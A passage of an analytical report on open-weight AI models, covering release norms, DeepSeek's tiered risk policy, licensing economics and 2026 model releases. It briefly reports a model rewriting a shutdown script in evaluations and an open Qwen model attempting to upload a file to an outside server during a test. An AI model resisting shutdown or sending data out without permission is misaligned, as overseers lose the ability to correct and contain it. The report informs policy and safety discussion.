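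Biologists have separate customs for sharing materials such as bacterial strains and cell lines. Journals usually expect authors to supply these materials to other scientists who want to repeat an experiment, but not to everyone, and American laboratories must register with the government before exchanging the most dangerous pathogens. This arrangement seems a better model for dangerous weights than the custom of publishing papers. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory that receives weights, unlike one that receives a virus, can email them to thousands of people.

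Atkinson calls equating open-source AI with scientific research a "false equivalence". He agrees that open models help scientists, for example with stable experiments and interpretability, but objects that developers use these benefits to excuse everything else. He writes that when critics point out that people misuse open models, supporters reply that more open models would help researchers solve the problem, and he considers this reply circular. He also thinks that many open developers, including some nonprofits, are trying to match commercial products when they could be doing fundamental research.

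His argument about circularity is a little unfair, since research on open models has improved safety testing. But he is right that a scientific benefit alone doesn't justify publishing. If it did, a developer could release any model, because researchers could learn something from every one. The developer also has to ask whether scientists could learn nearly as much from something less dangerous than a public download.

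### Would a paper and vetted access be enough?

A developer could publish a detailed paper, keep the weights on its own servers and let qualified researchers study the model there. This might serve science as well as open weights would, depending on what the researchers want to do.

| Research | What it requires | Would vetted access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a test score | Running the same version of the model | Yes, if the host keeps that version |
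| Finding out how the model works inside | Reading and altering its calculations | Yes, if the host allows this remotely |
| Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | Training the model further | Yes, if the host allows it |
| Repeating the original training | The data, the code and enormous computing power | No, but open weights wouldn't be enough either |
| Improving the model and publishing the result | A copy that others may share | No |

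Scientists can study a model's internals remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project based at Northeastern University, runs large open models and lets scientists inspect and change their calculations over the internet. A developer could offer the same service for a closed model, but it would have to prevent users from gradually extracting the weights.

The institutional problems look harder. Vetting takes time and favours people at well-known universities. OpenAI had to negotiate separately with each of its GPT-2 partners, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. Even then, a committee can't predict who will make the next useful discovery. A student who finds a strange behaviour in a downloaded model can study it without first explaining the project to anyone. The host could also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with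 Codex, or drop researchers whose findings embarrass it. The neutral board proposed in the Stanford survey could help prevent this, especially if it also decided how long the model had to stay available.

A paper that describes a model's training well enough for other scientists to repeat it also lets a rival repeat it and publish the resulting weights, as AlphaFold 3's competitors did. A developer worried about a dangerous capability would therefore have to leave out parts of the method. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety, and so left other scientists with little to reproduce.

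For most models, vetting would harm science more than it would improve safety. For a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, careful remote access seems clearly better than a public download, because most of the research in the table could still go ahead. But the companies with the best closed models don't offer outside scientists general access of this kind. Scientists often have to choose between open weights and an API that returns only text, so it isn't surprising that so many defend open weights.

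### Testing for the worst case

Since 2025, developers have put more effort into testing what a malicious user could do with a model before deciding how to release it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. The company fine-tuned the larger version to be dangerous, but that version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned version was also at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, so OpenAI released gpt-oss.

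This was a much better test than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting how often it refused. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's standard shifts over time, since it compared gpt-oss with whatever other models existed. They also point out that the company made the decision without outside oversight, although it had asked external experts to review its methods. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

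In April 2026 Anthropic used structured access to give trusted defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, much as security researchers do with coordinated disclosure. This approach did less for science, because researchers outside that group had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners told them.

Publishing safety tests is still unusual among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the documents released with DeepSeek's V3.2 in December 2025 didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

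### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its most capable models. This was a change from July, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The policy reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but makes publication conditional.

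DeepSeek will assess each model for four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological dangers
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, for example if a model copies or improves itself without permission

In each area it will compare the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, and assign the model to one of three tiers. A model with mediocre general scores could still be placed in the highest tier because of its skill in biology. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

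| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

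A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is how far the model stays below it. If an L3 model lacks the margin, DeepSeek can delay its release, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company judges hosted and downloadable versions separately. DeepSeek could therefore still offer the original model through its website and API.

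DeepSeek also says it will test every model without its server-side filters before publishing the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), released about a week before the policy, found that the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation but, according to the report, agreed the fee in advance and couldn't review or veto the findings.

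But removing the filters is a weaker test than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can also fine-tune it, so DeepSeek may underestimate the danger if it tests only the weights it plans to publish. AiF notes that attackers have already retrained open models to remove their restrictions, but the published accounts of the policy don't describe any test for such retraining.

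DeepSeek's committee for approving L2 and L3 releases will have at least seven members, possibly including outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. The staff who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Each new model's documentation will list the risks that DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. DeepSeek will review its AI risk management policy at least once a year.

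Outsiders still won't be able to check the most important decision. The red lines depend mainly on expert judgment and have no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. The norms of science would fit well here. DeepSeek could let independent experts review its tests before it publishes the weights. It could release the results afterwards, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

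### A standard that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have already released. For example, a DeepSeek model might score 85 on a hypothetical scale of hacking ability with a red line at 100.

| Strongest open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek model's tier |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | L3 |
| 70 | 95 | L2 |
| 90 | 95 | L1 |

The DeepSeek model is equally capable in all three cases, but the conditions for publishing it become less strict as competitors improve. The last step, from L2 to L1, is based on marginal risk, because criminals can already download a better model.

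The step from L3 to L2 is harder to justify. Only the best closed model has improved, and criminals can't use that one freely. DeepSeek could reply that defenders can use the better closed model to fix their software before the open one appears. This argument is reasonable for hacking if the fixes reach users in time, but it's much weaker for biology, because a better closed model doesn't quickly give everyone a vaccine.

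Releases with low marginal risk can also add up. Suppose several laboratories take turns publishing models, each scoring five points more than the best open model at the time. If the best open model starts at 70, the sixth release reaches the red line.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis, if accurate, should stop it from publishing that sixth model itself. But L1 models don't need the analysis, so if a less careful laboratory published a model that scored 105, DeepSeek could follow standard procedures and publish one that scored 104, even though both would be over the line. The second model might do real damage despite its lower score, because many more people could use it if it were small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

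The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai puts more weight on fixed limits. It adopts red lines for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set yellow lines more conservatively for open models, since the host of a closed model can catch some misuse that the publisher of an open one can't. They also want developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what the model enables those people to do and how well society could cope.

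Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. DeepSeek's decision to include it seems safer, since nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to resist control.

DeepSeek could fix much of the problem with its standard by doing a red-line analysis for every open release, whatever its tier, and by checking how far the best open model has advanced since a fixed date. If other laboratories adopted the same limits, a plaintiff might cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does.

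A norm against releasing untested weights would need someone to enforce it when laboratories refused to comply. In 1940 American physicists could rely on journal editors to hold back everyone's papers on fission. The nearest equivalent today is a site like Hugging Face, which could require safety test results before hosting a frontier model, much as medical journals require proof of ethical approval. A developer could still post the weights on its own website or on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, so the requirement would slow the spread of an untested model only if the main sites in both the United States and China enforced it.

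## Why would a company give away a costly model?

Laws and professional norms can stop a company from publishing a model, but they don't explain why it would want to publish one. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites an estimate that the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million. Meta published the weights for free in July 2024.

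Economists usually explain such releases as a way to compete. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), for example, draws on research in which companies open their software to cut costs or to enter price-sensitive markets. The company still needs income, so it may sell something else that people need in order to use the model, or give the model away now to win customers it can charge later.

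### Selling chips and computing power

Two goods are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. When flights get cheaper, for instance, people book more hotel rooms. AI models and computing power are complements because nobody can run a model without chips, so a free model can be very profitable for a company that makes chips or rents out computers.

Suppose businesses pay $100 to have AI process a batch of insurance claims, of which $60 pays for the model and $40 for the computing. They have a million batches processed a year. On each batch, a cloud company earns $10 of profit on the computing and an AI laboratory earns $30 on the model. Then another developer publishes an equally good model for free. Processing a batch now costs $40, and businesses have 2.2 million processed a year.

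| | Model costs $60 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a workload | $100 | $40 |
| Workloads a year | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| Cloud company's profit | $10 million | $22 million |
| Laboratory's profit | $30 million | none |

The cloud company gains $12 million a year, and the laboratory loses its $30 million. If one company owned both businesses, giving the model away would cut its profit from $40 million to $22 million, so it would keep charging for the model. Giving the model away would raise its profit only if it were earning less than $12 a workload on the model.

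The cloud company does best when someone else pays for the training. If it had to spend $20 million a year to train competitive models, the extra $12 million wouldn't cover the cost. And if four cloud companies shared the market equally, each would gain only $3 million, whichever of them had paid for the model. Cloud companies therefore have a strong reason to welcome open models but a weaker reason to train them. A chipmaker that supplied all four would be better placed, since it would sell more chips wherever people ran the model.

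Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, is in roughly this position. It publishes its own Nemotron models, some with their training data, and since August it has offered Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a trial service (NVIDIA, 2026). Microsoft rents out computing power through its Azure cloud. GZERO Media points out that open models increase demand for both companies' products, which helps explain why both companies opposed restrictions on Chinese models in July.

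Nvidia's sales kept growing after the release of DeepSeek-R1, although investors at first expected cheap open models to hurt the company. Its shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, because the model took so little computing to train that laboratories seemed likely to need fewer chips. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total after they learn to use it efficiently. Open models don't account for all of the growth, since the use of closed models also grew enormously.

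The market's reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 looked more like the invented example. Over two days, shares in Z.ai fell 35.1% and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Both are Chinese developers that mainly sell AI models and services. Alibaba, which develops models but also has a large cloud business, fell only 0.7%, and Microsoft fell 0.5%. Taboga warns that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved prices on those days.

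Alibaba trains open models and sells the computing to run them. By June 2025 it had published more than 200 models in its Qwen family, which people had downloaded over 300 million times, according to TIME (2025). At the time it was planning its largest ever cloud expansion. *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* reports that until August 2026 Alibaba charged developers who used Qwen on its own cloud, but let customers run most of the open models in their own data centres for free.

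The weakness of this strategy is that an American company can run Qwen on Amazon's computers and pay Alibaba nothing. Alibaba has also begun to keep some of its best models closed.

### Catching up with the leaders

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in a letter published with Llama 3.1. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away Llama wouldn't hurt its revenue as it would for a company that sold access to models. Zuckerberg also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its phone apps depended on Apple's rules. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run, as they had done with the free operating system Linux. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers adopted them as a standard.

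*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts Meta, which could treat AI as a tool for its other businesses, with OpenAI, whose business was to have the best model. Zuckerberg's argument therefore held only as long as Meta had no interest in selling models, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

A company that is trying to catch up also has few sales to lose and badly needs attention. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that it was received so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. The open Kimi K2 Thinking model helped quadruple Moonshot's overseas API revenue between September and November 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Some of this success must be due to quality,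 since the later models were much better than the first.

Publishing weights also lets a company benefit from the work of outside engineers, who may find ways to run the model faster or adapt it to new tasks. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, found that the share of new modified versions based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. To improve its own models, the original developer still has to find the useful ideas in these versions and apply them to its next model.

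Openness may also help with recruitment. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* cites a former employee of the code-sharing site GitHub who thinks open source is how China trains so many AI researchers. If so, every Chinese laboratory benefits, including those that publish nothing.

A challenger can also use an open model to push down the leaders' prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Because anyone could host R1, competition kept its price close to the cost of renting the chips. If OpenAI had matched that price, it would have earned less from all its existing customers. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

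### When does openness help a rival?

A developer that publishes a lot can make it easier for customers to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically, using the case of a software company that pays a developer to use its AI model and spends money adapting it for an app. Later, a second developer offers a competing model. The more the first developer has published, the cheaper its model is to adapt, but the software company can reuse some of the published material with the competitor's model.

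What may keep the software company from switching is experience. Its engineers learn how the first model behaves and where it fails, and much of this knowledge is useless for another model. The first developer's best strategy depends on how valuable the experience is:

- If experience matters little, the developer should publish everything, charge a high fee while it can, and let the customer leave.
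- If experience matters more, it should keep the fee high but publish less, so that switching is harder.
- If experience matters a great deal, it should lower the fee and publish more than in the middle case. The customer then uses the model heavily, learns a lot about it and stays.

So a developer might be very open because it doesn't expect to keep its customers, or fairly open because it is confident that it will. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. If the law makes switching too easy, the developer has no reason to charge a low fee at first, and customers may adapt the model less than before.

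In this analysis, the developer collects a fee whenever the customer uses its model, even if it has published everything. This is true of a company that hosts its own model or charges for a licence, but not of one that releases weights under Apache 2.0 and lets other companies host them without paying a fee.

### Borrowing other companies' computers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. Within days it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power. Computing power was already short in March, when CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that some business customers had offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

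American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy more advanced chips. But if a company publishes its weights, hosts in other countries can run the model on chips they already own. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, as saying this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity". Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, and Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different AI services.

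The shortage didn't cause the release, since Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched the model. Chan thinks limited computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories but is not the full explanation for it.

Customers who use K3 through another host pay that host. Under an ordinary open-source licence, Moonshot would have gained publicity from them but no money.

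### What does Kimi K3's licence require?

Moonshot wrote its own licence to get a share of this income. If a company runs a "model as a service" business and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold counts all their revenue, including revenue from other products.

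The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the definition of "model as a service", which means giving outsiders access to a language model that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes finished products with the model built in and services that only pass requests to another host.

| User of Kimi K3 | Does it need an agreement with Moonshot? |
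|---|---|
| A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff | No |
| A start-up that sells a legal research app with K3 built in | No |
| A hosting company with total revenue of $5 million | No |
| Amazon, if its cloud customers can send requests to K3 | Yes |

A separate clause requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million of *monthly* revenue to display the model's name in their products. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a similar naming rule but didn't require hosts to make a deal.

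Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Nellis and Baptista's sources said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of hosts' revenue from K3. The American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed that it had an agreement with Moonshot but didn't give the terms. In August Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies hadn't settled how to divide the revenue or check how much customers used the model.

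K3's size makes the licence more valuable. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and analysts told Reuters that few customers would pay for the computers to run it themselves. Most people will therefore use K3 through Moonshot or a host that has to pay Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, most hosts on OpenRouter charged the same prices as Moonshot. Competition between hosts had made R1 cheap, but a host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to cut prices.

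Charging hosts also creates a legal risk. American officials can't easily stop people from downloading a public file, but Interconnected argues that they could block Moonshot's contracts with American hosts. In Europe, the licence probably fails the Commission's test for an open-source model, because it requires large hosts to get special permission.

Nellis and Baptista reported in August that Alibaba planned similar terms for its next large model, Qwen3.8-Max.

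### Selling services around an open model

A company can also charge for help with a model that it gives away. A bank that downloads a model under an "as is" licence has no guarantee that the model will work, so it may pay the developer to install it on the bank's computers, adapt it and fix problems. The French company Mistral does this kind of work and also sells closed models. It has released many smaller models under permissive licences, but charges for larger ones such as Mistral Medium 3, which it launched in May 2025.

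Z.ai's accounts show that it earned 533.9 million yuan ($77 million) from private installation in 2025, nearly three times as much as from its cloud services (Mo and Chen, 2026).

That changed quickly. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows cloud revenue of 825 million yuan ($123 million), up from 29 million a year earlier. Private installation, which the company had deliberately scaled back, brought in 129 million. Z.ai also roughly doubled its average API price between the start of the year and late August.

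Z.ai published the weights of its main models but still earned most of its money by running models for customers, who evidently thought the convenience was worth paying for. Z.ai also argues that distributing a model widely brings in feedback from real tasks, which helps the company improve it.

The original developer has another advantage as a host, because it can start selling access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot was the only company offering K3 for the first 11 days.

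### What does the Chinese government want from open models?

China's central and local governments support AI companies through investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing power. This makes it easier for a laboratory to survive while giving models away. Taboga cautions that good engineering and commercial strategy also help keep the prices of Chinese models low, and that outsiders can't easily separate their effects from those of subsidies.

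The Chinese government also has political reasons to encourage open release. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. If other countries build their services on Chinese models, China may gain influence over their technology. Singapore's government already uses Qwen in its AI programme. Free Chinese models also make it harder for American companies to profit from their enormous spending on data centres.

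These aims can conflict with a company's interests. A foreign government that runs Qwen for free may be useful to Beijing, but Alibaba earns nothing from it. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, says Chinese officials want companies that can compete with American rivals while keeping some of the economic benefits in China. Official support hasn't led every company to publish its best work. Thorbecke notes that ByteDance, which created TikTok, has kept its models closed.

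### How many people use open models, and what do they save?

*The ATOM Report* counted 2.04 billion total downloads of open models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Thorbecke reported in April that Qwen accounted for more than half of all downloads of open models. Xu and colleagues cite an August count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Software may download the same model many times, while a single copy on a host's servers can answer millions of requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records because public download counts were less precise.

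OpenRouter's figures measure how much text models process. Taboga compares OpenRouter's total traffic with the traffic of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four American companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
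| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in the first half of 2026, yet their traffic was almost 40 times higher than in January 2025. Open models therefore seem to have attracted a great deal of new use as well as taking some from closed models. OpenRouter's data probably overstate the shift, because its customers can switch models easily and most people who use ChatGPT or Claude don't go through it.

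Moving more work from closed to open models could save users around $25 billion a year worldwide, as estimated in a study Taboga describes of OpenRouter traffic between May and September 2025. During that period, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance, but customers still used closed models for about 80% of their tokens.

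That is an estimate of possible savings. Some customers may need the missing 10% of performance, and others would have to rebuild their software around a new model. Prices per token can also mislead, since some models use many more tokens than others to do the same work. K3's listed price for output was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 wrote unusually long answers. Running the same set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. The tests cost $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a weaker model.

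### Has any company recovered its training costs?

No published accounts show a company earning enough from an open frontier model to pay for its development. The best evidence comes from Z.ai and MiniMax, because both are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and must publish their results. These are the figures for the first half of 2026, including those in MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

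| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |

Gross profit, the revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, covered about 12% of Z.ai's research and development spending and 7% of MiniMax's. That spending includes more than training, and MiniMax also sells video tools and other products, so the figures don't show the profit or loss on any single model. But both companies would need to earn far more from each customer, or find many more customers, to pay for their research. Z.ai's revenue was five times as high as a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times as high.

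Moonshot has grown even faster. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $100 million in March 2026 and reached $300 million in June. Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* put it at $1 billion in October, with $2 billion expected by December. Most of this growth came after the launch of K3, but the published reports don't show how much of it came from other hosts or how much Moonshot spends on training.

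DeepSeek's costs might have been the easiest to recover. It reported spending about $5.6 million on the computing to train R1's base model and $294,000 on the later stage that taught the model to reason. These figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and some analysts doubt them. DeepSeek is private and doesn't publish its profits.

Nvidia can easily afford to train open models, but nobody outside the company can tell how many extra chips they help it sell.

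For now, investors are paying for much of the research. Z.ai raised $555 million when it went public in January, and Moonshot's latest private funding round valued it at about $50 billion. An analyst at Counterpoint Research told reporters that an open model is a powerful way to reach users but not a complete business, and that selling shares can pay for the next round of training but doesn't create lasting income.

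Supporters of open models often point out that companies like Amazon have made a great deal of money from free software such as Linux. But many companies and volunteers shared the work of writing Linux and could keep improving it for decades. An AI developer usually pays for the whole training run itself, and may need to train a better model within months to keep its customers.

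## Why do companies keep their best models closed?

A company that sells access to a closed model can charge far more than the model costs to run, because customers can't get it anywhere else. The difference has to pay for the training, the failed experiments and the next model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can sell the same model without paying for any of this.

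### How much can rival hosts take?

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge $5 per million and sell 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. It earns $400 million above its running costs, or $100 million after paying for training.

If the developer publishes the weights at launch, competition between hosts pushes the price down to $1.20 per million tokens. People use three times as many tokens, but the developer serves only a third of them, at a profit of 20 cents per million. It makes $20 million, and the other hosts, which didn't pay to train the model, make $40 million between them.

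The developer could also sell the model for nine months, publish the weights and then compete with other hosts. Suppose that if the model stayed closed, 80% of its sales would come in those nine months.

| When the developer publishes | Earnings above running costs | Result after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $400 million | $100 million profit |
| At launch | $20 million | $280 million loss |
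| After nine months | $324 million | $24 million profit |

A developer that waits before publishing its model keeps most of the income, but still makes $76 million less than it would by keeping the model closed. To make up the difference, it would need to expect at least that much from publicity, outside improvements or sales of something else.

Something like this has happened in China. According to the technology site BestHub, the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu began selling coding subscriptions that ran on other companies' open models, for much less than the models' developers charged. MiniMax responded with a stricter licence that kept personal and academic use free. Moonshot addressed the same problem by requiring large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate a deal.

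Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has argued that open weights will destroy the investment needed to build frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he can't also claim that the frontier is far ahead and valuable, since customers would then keep paying for it. The reply is right as long as the closed developer stays ahead. But the best open models are only months behind, so each closed model has little time to earn back its costs.

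### Why does distillation worry closed developers?

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model. A rival can distill a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, which takes much less computing than starting from scratch. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies.

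A company that hosts its model can at least look for suspicious accounts and close them. If the weights are public, a rival can privately generate as many answers as it likes and see the probability of every possible next word, which is more useful for training a new model than the answers alone. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, says that fear of distillation is one reason the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models. This fear makes more sense for newer models, because a rival has little to learn from a two-year-old model if it can already download a better one.

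Companies also routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the US trade representative regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft, while supporters of open models fear that rules against it could also restrict independently developed models. Some critics think Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

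Investors also push companies to keep their models closed. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. That valuation depends on years of growing sales, which free copies of its best model would threaten. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, have much less money to spend while they wait for customers. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* estimates that investors from the Gulf states have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

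### Which companies changed course in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, several companies known for open models launched closed ones. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Z.ai announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. According to ChinaTalk, the companies did this because their teams "need to make money". The Chinese government had praised open source in policy documents but provided little money for it.

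Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open-source later versions, Fortune (2026) reported. According to press reports from before the launch, Meta planned to keep new models closed at first, for safety and competitive reasons, and to open versions of them later.

Over the summer, though, developers published several of the strongest open models yet. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

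Meta also returned to open models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight model, distilled from a larger Muse model, that Meta released on 10 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but took about two months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-weight model on 15 October, with extra safety training and a licence that lets many developers, but not all, use it for free.

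By then Meta had a more advanced model to sell, the recently launched Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, only as a hosted model. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that smaller versions will follow soon.

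| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo | Closed |
| April | Meta's Muse Spark | Closed |
| June | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Open |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Open, but large hosts need an agreement |
| August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Open |
| By October | Meta's Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Open, with limited commercial terms |
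| November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| November | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba also announced safety measures for Qwen4-Max. It kept training data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data that would improve the model's skill at attacking, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The announcement followed a report by the AI company Cohere that a smaller, open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But removing the attack data would also have made Qwen4-Max safer to publish, so it doesn't explain why Alibaba kept the weights closed. If Alibaba had released them, rival hosts would probably have charged less than its price of $4.50 per million tokens of output.

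In most of these cases, companies publish a model when exclusive control of it is worth little to them or when they have another way to charge for it. Muse Glimmer is small, Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model, and Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to pay.

Z.ai is a partial exception, because it published its leading models under licences that let others host them. It was still trying to win customers from better-known companies, and in the first half of 2026, unlike the year before, its own cloud service brought in most of its revenue. ChinaTalk observes that it's easier to create excitement with an open model than with a closed one nobody wants to pay for. ChinaTalk also expected future open releases to be slightly worse than the best Chinese models, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 soon proved that prediction wrong.

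Meta has another reason to publish its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has described other laboratories' prices as "very extreme", with "very high margins". A price war would hurt those laboratories more than Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising.

### Who signed the July letter?

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and in July the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about the risks of powerful open models. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

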